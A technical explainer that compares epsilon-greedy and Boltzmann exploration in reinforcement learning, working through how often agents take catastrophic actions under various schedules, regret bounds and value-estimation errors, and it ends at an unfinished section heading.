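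With Boltzmann exploration, nearly all of a Q-learner's falls come early. Once the agent has learned the gap of about 100 between the value of a fall and that of the best move, it can walk along the edge indefinitely at τ = 1 without falling. Before then, the starting values of 0 are optimistic, so the agent soon tries the fatal move on each of the eleven squares beside the cliff. With a learning rate of 0.2, one fall lowers that move's estimate to −20 or below, while the best alternative never drops below −13. The gap is then at least 7, and the probability of another fall from that square is less than 0.001 per visit. The agent would fall about a dozen times in all, compared with roughly 150 times in 500 episodes for an epsilon-greedy Q-learner. If a fall destroyed the agent, this advantage would matter little, because both agents would probably be lost within the first few episodes.

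### How on-policy learning lowers exposure

The value SARSA learns for arriving on a square, averaged over the agent's possible next actions, is the greedy action's value minus the sum of each action's probability times its gap from that value. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, the fatal move subtracts 0.025 × 100, or 2.5 points, for every edge square the route crosses. Ten edge squares subtract about 25 points, while a detour along the second row from the edge subtracts 2. For a general ε, the ten edge squares subtract about 250ε, so the edge route becomes better again once ε falls below about 0.008. A SARSA agent whose ε shrinks during training will therefore drift back towards the cliff.

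The ranking reverses in the same way in the three-state example from Singh and colleagues. The agent has two actions, l and r. In state y, r leads towards state z, where r is a serious mistake. When half of all actions are exploratory, the value of r in y drops by 17.2 points, from 75.8 to 58.6, and the value of l drops by 16.1, from 74.9 to 58.8. Because r is riskier, it loses 1.1 points more than l, slightly more than its original lead of 0.9.

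Although the difference is only 0.2 points, the effect on exposure is large. If the exploratory actions are uniform draws, an agent that ranks r first in y takes it 75% of the time, and one that ranks l first takes r 25% of the time. Either agent makes the mistake on a quarter of its visits to z, so ranking l first lowers the chance of a mistake per visit to y from about 19% to about 6%. With a low enough exploration rate, the agent would still rank r first, and on-policy learning would not reduce exposure. Singh and colleagues note that the difference can be larger in other environments.

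Under Boltzmann exploration, an action whose value is Δ below the best action's lowers the state's value by at most Δ exp(−Δ/τ). This bound is largest at Δ = τ, where it is about 0.37τ. At τ = 1, a fall with Δ = 100 therefore lowers the state's value by practically nothing, while a scratch with Δ = 1 can lower it far more. As a result, a Boltzmann SARSA agent that has learned how bad the fall is still has little reason to keep away from the cliff. It avoids falling because it is unlikely to choose that action at each step, whereas epsilon-greedy SARSA avoids falling by staying farther from the edge. Staying farther away protects the agent better if the values later become wrong, as they can when a neural network estimates them.

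The simplest form of SARSA also needs at least two falls from an edge square before it has any reason to avoid that square. On the first fall, the agent updates the previous move before it sees the result, using the fatal move's old value of 0. The penalty affects the previous move's value only on the second fall from the same square. An agent that cannot survive the first fall therefore gains nothing from being on-policy.

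### Harms that take several bad moves

An epsilon-greedy agent is safer farther from the cliff because a fall requires more unlucky draws in a row. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) gives the probability of any particular sequence of k exploratory actions as (ε/m)ᵏ. On the second row from the cliff, a fall takes two downward moves. If the agent heads back up whenever it lands on the edge row, both moves must be random, which has probability 0.025², or about 0.0006, at each square. Over ten squares, the chance of a fall is about 0.6%, compared with 22% on the edge row. On the top row, where a fall takes three random downward moves, it is about 0.02%.

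For Boltzmann exploration, the bound for a sequence is the product of the bounds for its steps, exp(−(Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/τ). If outcomes are deterministic, rewards undiscounted and values correct, the gaps add up to the total reward the agent loses by following the sequence instead of acting well. Call this loss L. Then

P(sequence) ≤ exp(−L/τ)

The bound is the same no matter how many steps there are or how the loss is spread over them. Most of the protection usually comes from the last step at which the agent can still turn back.

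The chance of catastrophe under epsilon-greedy therefore depends heavily on the number of bad moves k and not on the size of the loss L, whereas the Boltzmann bound depends on L and not on k. Boltzmann exploration is guaranteed to be at least as safe as epsilon-greedy when τ is below L/(k ln(m/ε)), a threshold that shrinks as k grows. For a loss of 20 with four actions and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 5.4 for a single bad move and 1.8 for three in a row. With a loss of 10 and τ = 1, the Boltzmann bound is 0.000045, which is far below epsilon-greedy's 0.025 for one bad move but about three times its 0.000016 for three.

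These figures assume that every bad step is chosen at random. If the greedy policy already takes some of those steps, they don't lower the probability of reaching the catastrophe.

### Exploration that repeats a random action

Epsilon-greedy rarely strays far from the greedy path, which keeps it away from distant hazards but also makes it a poor explorer. In an open grid where the greedy policy walks straight down, Dabney and colleagues found that an agent with ε up to 0.5 was very unlikely to leave a narrow band around that path. Szita and Lőrincz note that exploration time under both epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration can grow exponentially with the number of states. In one of their comparisons, on a 50 × 50 maze, epsilon-greedy found the goal in none of 20 runs at ε = 0.2 and in 4 at ε = 0.4, while their own method found it in all 20. Hazards deep inside such a maze may stay unknown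 for most of a training run, so the agent can still be trying dangerous actions for the first time very late in training.

Dabney and colleagues proposed εz-greedy exploration to help the agent reach more distant states. The agent still picks a random action with probability ε, but then repeats it for n steps, where n is drawn at random with probability proportional to 1/n². About 39% of these actions last at least two steps, 24% at least three and 6% at least ten.

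The change removes most of the protection the agent got from keeping its distance from the cliff. On the second row, the agent falls if it draws a downward move that lasts two steps or more, which has a probability of 0.025 × 0.39, or about 0.01, at each square. Over ten squares this comes to about 9%, up from 0.6%. On the top row the chance rises from 0.02% to about 6%. The agent usually corrects a bad random move on the next step under ordinary epsilon-greedy, but under εz-greedy it must first finish the repeat, even if its values already show that the next step is fatal.

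On 57 Atari games, adding εz-greedy to the strong agent R2D2 raised the median score from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level and reduced the average shortfall on games where it trailed humans from 0.102 to 0.077. Dabney and colleagues expect the method to do significantly worse than epsilon-greedy in a grid with many "mines" that immediately end the episode. They suggest cutting a repeat short when the values change along the way, which might also help with safety if the agent has learned about the hazard. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a fixed distribution of repeat lengths was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact. Its method bases repetition on how new the current state is, so repeats could be longer where the agent knows least about the danger.

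### Experiments that compare the two rules

Researchers who compare epsilon-greedy with Boltzmann exploration usually report reward and seldom count harmful actions. Sometimes the rewards still allow an estimate.

Tokic and Palm (2012), in *Gradient Algorithms for Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs*, used a cliff task in which the cliff grew from 1 square to 10 after 200 episodes and to 20 after 1,000, when a distant goal worth 500 also appeared. The agents adjusted their own ε or τ according to the reward they earned. Averaged over 500 runs, with one setting per episode, VDBE-Softmax earned the most, followed by Max-Boltzmann, and both beat plain epsilon-greedy and plain softmax. Tokic and Palm do not report falls, but a purely random policy earned about −2,750 per episode. Since an episode had at most 200 steps at −1 each, that policy must have fallen at least 25 times per episode. Falls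 are much harder to infer from the trained agents' rewards. These agents all averaged above 0 by the end, but an agent that reaches the distant goal could fall four times on the way and still finish above 0.

In *Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Cruz, Wüppen and colleagues simulated a robot that uses seven actions to clear and wipe a table. Some mistakes, such as wiping the spot where a goblet stands, end the episode with a reward of −1. Success gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives −0.01, so the best possible total is 0.86. They trained 20 agents for 1,000 episodes at each setting. Softmax (Boltzmann) exploration ended at or near 0.86, while epsilon-greedy never did better than about 0.7 with Q-learning and 0.6 with SARSA.

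A failed episode earns at least 1.86 less than a perfect one, so the best epsilon-greedy agents failed in at most about 9% of late episodes with Q-learning and 14% with SARSA. The actual rates could plausibly be that high. At ε = 0.05, if one available action were fatal at each of 15 steps, exploration would cause about 10% of episodes to fail. Softmax agents must have hardly ever failed by the end, but at their best temperatures, 0.001 and 0.0001, they had also almost stopped exploring. Even an action that only wasted a step was worth at least 0.01 less than the best move, which made it about 20,000 times less likely to be chosen at τ = 0.001. The average rewards cannot show how many failures occurred under each rule before that point.

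Voos (2012), in *Robust Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs in Safety-Critical Applications*, looked at both worst-case and best-case performance in a changing environment, with service robots in mind. VDBE-Softmax seemed more suitable than epsilon-greedy or softmax because it was less sensitive to its exploration setting when something unexpected happened.

In Sasikumar's Atari experiment, SARSA agents played *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*, and whenever they explored, they drew an action either uniformly or from a Boltzmann distribution based on each action's estimated novelty. The Boltzmann version scored higher early in training, but the average scores were essentially the same later on. Because its distribution ignored the expected game reward, it would have made an unfamiliar move more likely even if that move led to death. The result is therefore not evidence about whether reward-based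 softmax avoids known dangers.

The strongest safety claim, that weighted exploration prevents catastrophic mistakes, comes from a bachelor's thesis on currency trading. In *Effects of exploration-exploitation strategies in dynamic Forex markets*, Serban (2025) trained DQN agents to buy, sell or hold on euro–dollar prices. The final epsilon-greedy agent made one trade and lost $178, with a largest peak-to-trough loss of $1,318. The Boltzmann agent made 1,380 trades and lost $45, with a largest loss of $363, and the Max-Boltzmann agent gained $641, with a largest loss of $550. These tests ran with exploration switched off, so the results do not measure mistakes caused by exploration, and each comes from one random seed. The epsilon-greedy agent probably failed to learn, since it made only one trade in the whole test period.

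*Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) comes closest to counting bad choices. In a bandit problem, there is only one state, and the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Kuleshov and Precup ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 choices on each of twelve problems, with 2 to 50 options, and tuned every method separately for each problem. Epsilon-greedy and softmax (another name for Boltzmann exploration) performed very similarly, with softmax usually slightly ahead. Tuning mattered more than the choice of rule. On one problem with ten options, raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.1 increased softmax's total loss, relative to always choosing the best option, from 8 to 53.

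They then simulated a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, using patient records from a real trial held in 2001–2002. Each simulated trial assigned 360 patients over 30 weeks, either to a buprenorphine–naloxone combination or to clonidine, which had worked much less well. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, the number of patients who received clonidine was:

| Assignment rule | In-patients | Out-patients |
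|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 180.0 | 179.8 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 23.8 | 26.4 |
| Softmax | 16.8 | 52.5 |

The counts fit the formulas' predictions. In the real trial, the two drugs' success rates were 77% and 22% among in-patients, a gap of 0.55, and 29% and 5% among out-patients, a gap of 0.24. The smaller gap tripled the number of choices of the less effective drug under softmax and raised it by about a tenth under epsilon-greedy. Receiving that drug is not a catastrophe, however, and the daily number of adverse effects per patient was almost the same under both rules.

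This program also had an uninformed period. Each patient's result took two weeks to arrive, so on average the program assigned 24 patients before it learned the first patient's result. Both treatments started with the same value, so softmax would have assigned about 12 of those 24 to clonidine at any temperature. That is most of the 16.8 in-patients who received it.

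## What temperature and epsilon schedules can guarantee

At a fixed ε or τ, the expected number of times an agent takes a catastrophic action grows in proportion to its exposure, so a long enough run exceeds any fixed risk limit. Designers therefore usually lower ε or τ on a schedule during training. A schedule can keep the total probability of a catastrophe below a limit, or ensure that the agent tries every action often enough to learn its true value, but these two aims conflict for any one action.

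### Meeting a risk budget

Suppose that the values are correct, that at most k catastrophic actions are available at each exposed step, and that each has a gap of at least Δ. By the one-step bound, a Boltzmann agent takes one of them with probability at most k exp(−Δ/τ) at each exposed step. The probability of at least one catastrophe in T exposed steps is no larger than the sum of the one-step probabilities, whether or not the steps are independent:

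P(at least one) ≤ kT exp(−Δ/τ)

To keep this below a risk budget δ, set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for the temperature:

τ ≤ Δ / ln(kT/δ)

The same calculation for epsilon-greedy gives ε ≤ mδ/(kT).

The robot beside the drop has a gap of 20 and an exposure of 40. Any temperature up to 2.4 keeps it within a budget of 1%. At 2.4, it still takes each harmless detour almost half as often as it goes forward. An epsilon-greedy robot would need ε = 0.001 to meet the same budget.

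Longer runs widen the difference. Take a state with four actions whose gaps are 0, 0.1, 5 and 10, where only the last action is catastrophic. With an exposure of one million and δ = 0.01, the highest permitted temperature is 10/ln(10⁸), or about 0.54, and the highest permitted ε is 0.00000004. The expected number of times the agent takes each action is then:

| Gap | Boltzmann, τ = 0.54 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
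|---|---|---|
| 0 | 546,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 454,000 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The epsilon-greedy agent averages 0.04 random draws over the whole run, so it has effectively stopped exploring. The Boltzmann agent keeps comparing the two best actions and occasionally tries the third. Cutting the budget δ by a factor of 100 lowers the temperature only from 0.54 to 0.43, but it lowers ε by the full factor of 100.

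T has to be an upper limit on the total exposure across all states, and Δ the smallest gap of any catastrophic action in any of them. A designer who doesn't know how long training will last can instead give each exposed step its own share of the budget. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, allowing a probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the n-th exposed step keeps the total below δ for a run of any length. The temperature at that step is then

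τₙ = Δ / ln(kπ²n²/(6δ))

With Δ = 10, k = 1 and δ = 0.01, the temperature starts at 1.96 and falls to 0.31 by the millionth exposed step. *B3O* (2026), a paper on choosing batches of experiments by Boltzmann sampling, divides its failure probability over time in the same way, where a failure means choosing an experiment whose score is too far below the best one. However, the paper uses that schedule only in its proof. Its own tests use a different schedule, with a constant that the user picks.

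### The convergence requirement

Estimates can't be relied on to converge to the true values unless the agent keeps trying every action. Singh and colleagues, in their 2000 paper on SARSA, stated the requirement in a form that also covers the agent's behaviour. They call a learning policy GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it meets two conditions:

1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
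2. In the limit, it takes only greedy actions.

SARSA provably learns the optimal values and ends up acting optimally if it stores values in a table, its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and its policy is GLIE (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration). A GLIE policy tries every action in every state infinitely often, but becomes greedy over time. With the same table and learning rates, Q-learning needs only the infinite exploration to learn the optimal values, but its policy must also become greedy for its behaviour during training to become optimal.

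They also give a GLIE schedule for each rule. Let n be the number of visits to the current state so far, and let C be the largest gap in that state. The schedules are

ε = c/n, with c between 0 and 1

β = ln n / C, which is the same as τ = C / ln n

Under the Boltzmann schedule, exp(−βC) = 1/n for the action with the largest gap, so its probability is between 1/(mn) and 1/n. Under the epsilon-greedy schedule, every non-greedy action has probability c/(mn).

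Both probabilities shrink towards 0, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying the action. The proof uses the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which concern infinite sequences of random events. If the sum of the events' probabilities is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, but the second lemma doesn't apply directly because the agent's choices aren't independent. Each choice changes the values, which changes the probabilities of later choices. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma, which adds up the probability of each choice given everything that happened before it.

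A direct calculation gives the same result. The chance that the agent avoids the action from visit j to visit N is at most the product of the terms 1 − 1/(mn) for n from j to N, which is roughly (j/N) to the power 1/m. For any j, this goes to 0 as N grows, so the agent will always eventually try the action again.

Therefore, no schedule can satisfy both GLIE and a risk budget below 1 for the same action in a state that the agent visits infinitely often. GLIE requires the agent to take the action eventually with probability 1, while the budget requires some chance that it never does.

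Over a finite run the conflict is a matter of numbers. With four actions, a million visits to the state and constant gaps, the expected number of tries is:

| Gap as a share of the largest gap | Boltzmann, τ = C/ln n | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.5/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 14 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 500 to 2,000 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 70,000 to 280,000 | 1.8 |

If the worst action is catastrophic, the agent has a 97% or higher chance of taking it at least once under Boltzmann exploration and an 84% chance under epsilon-greedy. These figures are for a single state, and the robot runs the same risk on every tile along the edge.

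The Boltzmann schedule also loses the main advantage of Boltzmann exploration, its sensitivity to how bad an action is. If the designer multiplies the penalty for the worst action by 100, C grows roughly a hundredfold and the temperature rises with it. The worst action's probability stays between 1/(mn) and 1/n, while every other bad action becomes more likely because its gap is now a smaller share of C. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 2017) therefore describes this schedule as similar in spirit to epsilon-greedy.

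Keeping ε constant doesn't solve the problem. SARSA still converges, but to the best policy for an agent that keeps exploring at that rate forever. Singh and colleagues find this somewhat self-contradictory. The proof needs the learning rate to shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent keeps taking exploratory actions, including any dangerous ones, without learning anything from them.

All of these results assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state. That assumption fails if the robot breaks when it falls off the platform, because it can't return to its earlier states.

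### Dropping only the actions with large gaps

With known values, a Boltzmann schedule can keep trying the moderately bad actions for ever and still respect a risk budget for the catastrophic ones. Choose a threshold g and set

τₙ = g / ln(n + n₀)

An action with gap d is then (n + n₀)^(−d/g) times as likely as the greedy action. The sum of these ratios over all visits is finite if d > g and infinite otherwise. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, the agent takes every action with a gap of at most g infinitely often and every other action only finitely often.

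A larger offset n₀ makes the finite total smaller. With g = 5 and n₀ = 100, the probability that the agent ever takes an action with a gap of 10 in that state is less than the sum of 1/(n + 100)², which is below 0.01. If 50 states contain such an action, n₀ = 5,000 keeps the combined probability below 0.01. Epsilon-greedy can't make exploratory actions less likely when their gaps are larger.

But the schedule drops every action whose estimated gap stays above g, even if the estimate is wrong. In practice the agent has to learn the gaps while the temperature is falling, so it may drop a good action after a few unlucky results.

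### Cooling while the values are still uncertain

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analysed this problem for bandits, which have only one state. They measured performance by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Taking an action N times adds ΔN to the regret, where Δ is the gap between its expected reward and the best action's, so a limit on regret also limits how often the agent takes each bad action.

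Even if a Boltzmann agent knows the average rewards exactly, it must cool at a minimum rate to keep its regret logarithmic in the number of steps T. With two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, the agent takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where β is the inverse temperature. This probability is at least half of exp(−βΔ). If β grows like ln(tΔ²)/Δ, where t is the number of steps so far, then exp(−βΔ) is 1/(Δ²t). The agent then takes the worse action on the order of ln T/Δ² times in T steps, and its regret is on the order of ln T/Δ. If β grows more slowly, regret grows faster than ln T/Δ.

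The second result shows that cooling too fast from the start can be much worse. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. After one try of each, there is a 40% chance that the better action has given 0, in which case the agent underestimates its average reward by 0.6. If β = 4 ln t, the agent then tries it again at step t with probability only 1/(1 + t²). These probabilities have a finite sum, and there is a 68% chance that the agent never tries the better action again. So in at least 27% of runs (0.4 × 0.68), it takes the worse action forever and loses 0.1 on average at every step. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that any schedule with β above 2 ln t throughout fails in this way on some problem with rewards between 0 and 1.

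2 ln t corresponds to a threshold of g = 0.5, which is exactly the gap when the better action has yielded no reward so far. The mechanism that lets the agent permanently abandon a catastrophic action also makes it abandon a good action after bad luck.

Errors of this kind are mostly underestimates. An agent keeps taking an action it overrates, which corrects the estimate, but it stops taking an action it underrates and so never learns the action's true value. Fast cooling is therefore more likely to make an agent miss a good action than repeat a disastrous one. This can still be dangerous if the missed action was the safest one available, such as a braking manoeuvre that happened to fail on its first try.

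Together, the two results mean that no single steadily cooling schedule does well on every problem, because when the gap Δ is below 0.5, the minimum cooling rate of about ln t/Δ is eventually faster than 2 ln t.

One solution is to keep the agent at a high temperature until its estimates are reliable. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues set β = 1 for the first 16e·m·ln T/Δ² steps, then switch to β = ln(tΔ²)/Δ. This keeps regret within a constant multiple of m ln T/Δ². However, the designer has to know the length of the run, T, and the smallest gap, Δ, in advance, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues admit that the schedule is artificial.

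The schedule also gives no protection against catastrophic actions. Its first phase uses β = 1, which is close to uniform choice when rewards are between 0 and 1. During that phase the agent takes every action, including any catastrophic one, at least 16 ln T/Δ² times on average. For T = 1 million steps and a smallest gap of Δ = 0.1, that is about 22,000 times. Even if every gap had the largest possible value of 1, it would be 221 times.

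### Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration

The underlying problem is that ordinary Boltzmann exploration ignores how much evidence supports each estimate. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues correct this by using another way to sample from a softmax. For each action, the method draws an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped but skewed to the right, multiplies it by τ and adds it to the action's value. It then takes the action with the highest total. The resulting probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones.

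Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration replaces the shared temperature with a separate noise scale for each action, σ/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action and σ measures how much rewards vary. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule, unlike plain softmax, favours less-tried actions, because they get more noise.

Once the agent has estimated the best action's value accurately, its chance per step of taking an action with gap Δ that it has tried N times is roughly exp(−Δ√N/σ). This chance falls only with further tries, not with time, so the agent takes the action again after about exp(Δ√N/σ) steps. Over T steps, N climbs to about (σ ln T/Δ)². With σ = 1 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 191 tries for a gap of 1 and two for a gap of 10. The proven regret bound has the same form, with each bad action contributing on the order of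 σ² ln²T/Δ, and the agent doesn't need to know T or the gaps.

If an action is catastrophic, even one of the two tries may be too many. The agent can't avoid the first, because the noise scale is infinite when N is 0, so it has to take every action once before it can use the rule. It therefore can't meet a 1% risk budget unless someone removes the dangerous action or supplies a starting estimate and count for it.

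For rewards that are occasionally extreme, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues offer a variant that dampens large rewards and penalties before averaging them. This steadies the estimates but weakens the effect of a first accident. For example, an action might incur a penalty of 1,000 once in a thousand tries, with the other actions worth about 0 and σ set to 31.6 to match. If the accident happens on the first try, the dampened estimate is about −198 instead of −1,000. The chance of repeating the action at the next step is then about 0.002, compared with about 10⁻¹⁴ without dampening.

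In *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019) fix the problem more bluntly. Their algorithm alternates ordinary Boltzmann phases, each twice as long as the last, with short phases in which the agent takes every action in turn. The forced phases can be very short, and very small amounts of forced exploration worked well in their experiments. With the simplest settings and four actions, the agent is forced to take each action 153 times in the first million steps. It takes every action once within the first four steps, so if any of them is catastrophic, a catastrophe is certain.

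### How many tries any good learner needs

Better algorithms can reduce these numbers only up to a point. Lai and Robbins proved a classic lower bound on regret, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give as on the order of σ² ln T/Δ for each bad action. Dividing by the gap gives a minimum number of tries on the order of σ² ln T/Δ². The bound applies to algorithms that do well on every problem of a given kind. (An algorithm that always picks the first action has no regret when that action happens to be the best, but it fails everywhere else.)

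An agent has to keep trying an action that looks bad, because the bad results may be due to luck. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance that N tries make an action look worse than it is by Δ is about exp(−NΔ²/(2σ²)). An agent that will run for T steps has to reduce this chance to about 1/T before it can neglect the action, which takes N = 2σ² ln T/Δ² tries. For σ = 1 and a million steps, that is 28 tries when the gap Δ is 1 and 0.28 when it is 10. A dangerous action is therefore quick to identify when the gap is large relative to the noise, but the number of tries needed still grows without limit as the run gets longer.

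The bound requires far more tries when accidents are rare. The shortcut from the previous section earns 0.5 more than any alternative but causes an accident, with a penalty of 1,000, once in a thousand tries. It would be the best action if accidents happened less than once in 2,000 tries, and those two rates are hard to tell apart. For rewards with two possible values, Lai and Robbins's formula gives about 71,000 tries in a million steps, which would cause about 71 accidents. An algorithm that takes the shortcut much less often will do badly in cases where accidents are rare enough to make the shortcut the best action.

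A designer who cares more about accidents than about regret can accept that loss. The bound also no longer applies if someone tells the agent which action is dangerous, because the agent then has nothing left to find out.

### Q-learning over many states

Bandits leave out the main difficulty of reinforcement learning, which is that actions affect later states. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Rahul Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the first regret bounds for ordinary Q-learning in this setting when the agent explores using its current values, with no bonus for trying uncertain actions. GLIE guarantees convergence only in the limit, with no indication of how long it takes. The new guarantees hold with high probability at every point in training, but they require far more exploration.

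The Boltzmann schedule in their analysis is

τₙ = 1 / (b ln(n + n₀))

where n now counts all training steps and b sets the rate of cooling. Rewards lie between 0 and R, so action values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ). The one-step lower bound then gives every action, in every state, a probability of at least

(n + n₀)^(−κ) / m, with κ = bR/(1 − γ)

The regret bound requires κ to be no more than 1/8. Suppose that one of the four actions available at every step is catastrophic, and that n₀ is small compared with the length of the run. Summing the lower bound over a million steps gives at least 50,000 expected tries of the catastrophic action. The proof also requires n₀ to be large enough, which lowers the figure somewhat, but it is still about 42,000 when n₀ is one million.

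With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, and the cooling is so slow that the temperature must still be at least 58 after a million steps. For an action with a gap of 100, a risk budget of 1% over those steps would require a temperature of 5.4 or less.

Even with all this exploration, the guarantee on regret is weak. As κ shrinks, one part of the bound shrinks, but another grows because the agent takes bad actions more often. Balancing the two gives a regret bound of at best about N^0.94 after N steps, and close to N when the smallest gap in the problem is small.

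To remove the dependence on the gap, Rahul Singh and colleagues analyse a smoothed version of epsilon-greedy. With probability ε the agent picks uniformly, and otherwise it samples from a softmax whose temperature falls quickly enough that the choice is nearly greedy. Here ε = (n + n₀)^(−d), and the temperature is (n + n₀)^(−e) for a small positive e. If a measures how slowly the learning rate falls, the conditions include

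2a + 6d + 3e < 1

The best regret bound, close to N^0.9, comes from a = d = 0.1. With these values and a small n₀, ε is still 0.25 after a million steps and takes 10²⁰ steps to fall to 0.01. In the first million steps, the agent takes each of four available actions at least 70,000 times on average.

If the designer wants the values to converge but does not need the regret bound, a can be 0 and d can approach 1/6. The agent then takes each action at least 30,000 times in the first million steps. The Boltzmann conditions give the same figure because κ can also approach 1/6.

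These conditions are sufficient for the proofs but may be far from necessary. The GLIE schedules also converge, though perhaps much more slowly, and they need only 4 to 14 tries of the worst action in a million visits. Rahul Singh and colleagues leave open whether their N^0.9 can be lowered to the N^(2/3) known for epsilon-greedy in bandits. Even N^(2/3) would allow thousands of random actions in a million steps. The figures of 30,000 to 70,000 therefore reflect the guarantees that researchers can currently prove, and an agent might learn well with much less exploration.

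The analysis also assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state, whatever policy it follows, so like the GLIE results, it does not cover damage that ends the run.

### When there is no way back

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it never resets, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They consider agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every such environment the value of what the agent does converges, with probability 1, to the best value still achievable from its current position. Because the comparison is only with what is still achievable, an agent in a trap where nothing it does makes any difference counts as optimal from then on.

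Cohen and colleagues also assume that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, they prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent such as an autopilot could hardly lose every means of destroying itself and still do its job.

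The agent can never be sure it has found the best course of action, because some possible environment always matches everything it has seen but gives near-maximal reward forever after some sequence of actions it has stopped trying. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying the sequence. If each attempt has at least a fixed positive chance of destroying the agent, infinitely many attempts make its destruction certain.

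The theorem does not directly cover either exploration rule, because neither is asymptotically optimal in environments this general. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent with ε = 1/t can fail to learn about something observable only at exponentially growing intervals. But GLIE leads to the same two outcomes in a simple case. If the first fall destroys the robot, a GLIE robot with probability 1 either falls or visits the edge only finitely often.

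Cohen and colleagues take this as a criticism of the standard assumption that every state is reachable from every other, which makes every mistake recoverable. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm designed for a world without irreversible mistakes ignores them, so it may fail catastrophically where they are possible.

The result holds in the limit and doesn't specify when the disaster happens, so it doesn't rule out keeping a finite training run within a risk budget. It also depends on requiring the agent to be optimal in every possible environment. Cohen and colleagues drop that requirement in their agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to 0. In a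 simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

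## When a neural network estimates the values

The schedules in the previous section assume a table in which every action value has its own entry and eventually becomes correct. An agent that works from camera images or dozens of sensor readings meets too many states for a table. It instead uses function approximation, in which a model with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, computes the values from features of the state. All states share the same parameters, so an update in one state also changes the values in others. This lets the agent estimate values in states it has never visited, but its estimate for a catastrophic action can also become wrong long after it has learned to avoid that action.

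### How far errors loosen the bounds

Suppose that every estimate is within e of the true value and that a catastrophic action has a true gap of Δ. In the worst case, the network overestimates the catastrophic action by e and underestimates the best action by e. The estimated gap is then Δ − 2e, and the Boltzmann bound becomes

P(a | s) ≤ exp(−(Δ − 2e)/τ)

The errors multiply the old bound by exp(2e/τ), so the bound is more sensitive to them at low temperatures. With Δ = 10, the earlier risk-budget calculation allowed a temperature of 0.54 for a 1% risk over a million exposed steps. At that temperature, errors of 2 raise the bound about 1,600 times, and the expected number of catastrophes could rise from 0.01 to as many as 16. (An error that shifts every value in a state by the same amount is harmless, because it cancels out of the gap.)

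Under epsilon-greedy, errors cannot make the catastrophic action the greedy action as long as 2e is less than Δ, so its probability stays at ε/m. When 2e exceeds Δ, the catastrophic action can become the greedy action, and its probability then rises to 1 − ε + ε/m. The table gives the highest probability that errors of each size can produce in a state with four actions, at the settings that met the 1% budget.

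| Largest error e | Boltzmann, τ = 0.54 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.0000004 | 0.00000001 |
| 2 | 0.000016 | 0.00000001 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.00000001 |
| 6 | 0.975 | almost 1 |

For moderate errors, epsilon-greedy is much safer here, although it hardly explores at such a small ε. With errors of 6, neither rule gives any protection. Lowering the temperature then increases the risk, because a cooler Boltzmann agent takes the top-ranked action more reliably, even if that action is catastrophic.

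A designer who knows e can allow for it by setting τ to at most (Δ − 2e)/ln(kT/δ). For e = 2 this lowers the maximum temperature from 0.54 to 0.33, and for e = 5 no temperature is low enough. But e is hard to know in advance, since measuring it would require the true values.

Errors that average out to zero also raise the risk. If the estimated gap is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the average probability of the catastrophic action under Boltzmann exploration at τ = 0.54 rises several hundredfold, because an unusually small gap adds far more risk than an equally unusual large one removes. Under epsilon-greedy, the same noise gives the catastrophic action the highest estimated value about three times in ten million, which is around 30 times the probability of picking it at random with ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸.

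### Why the errors lean upward

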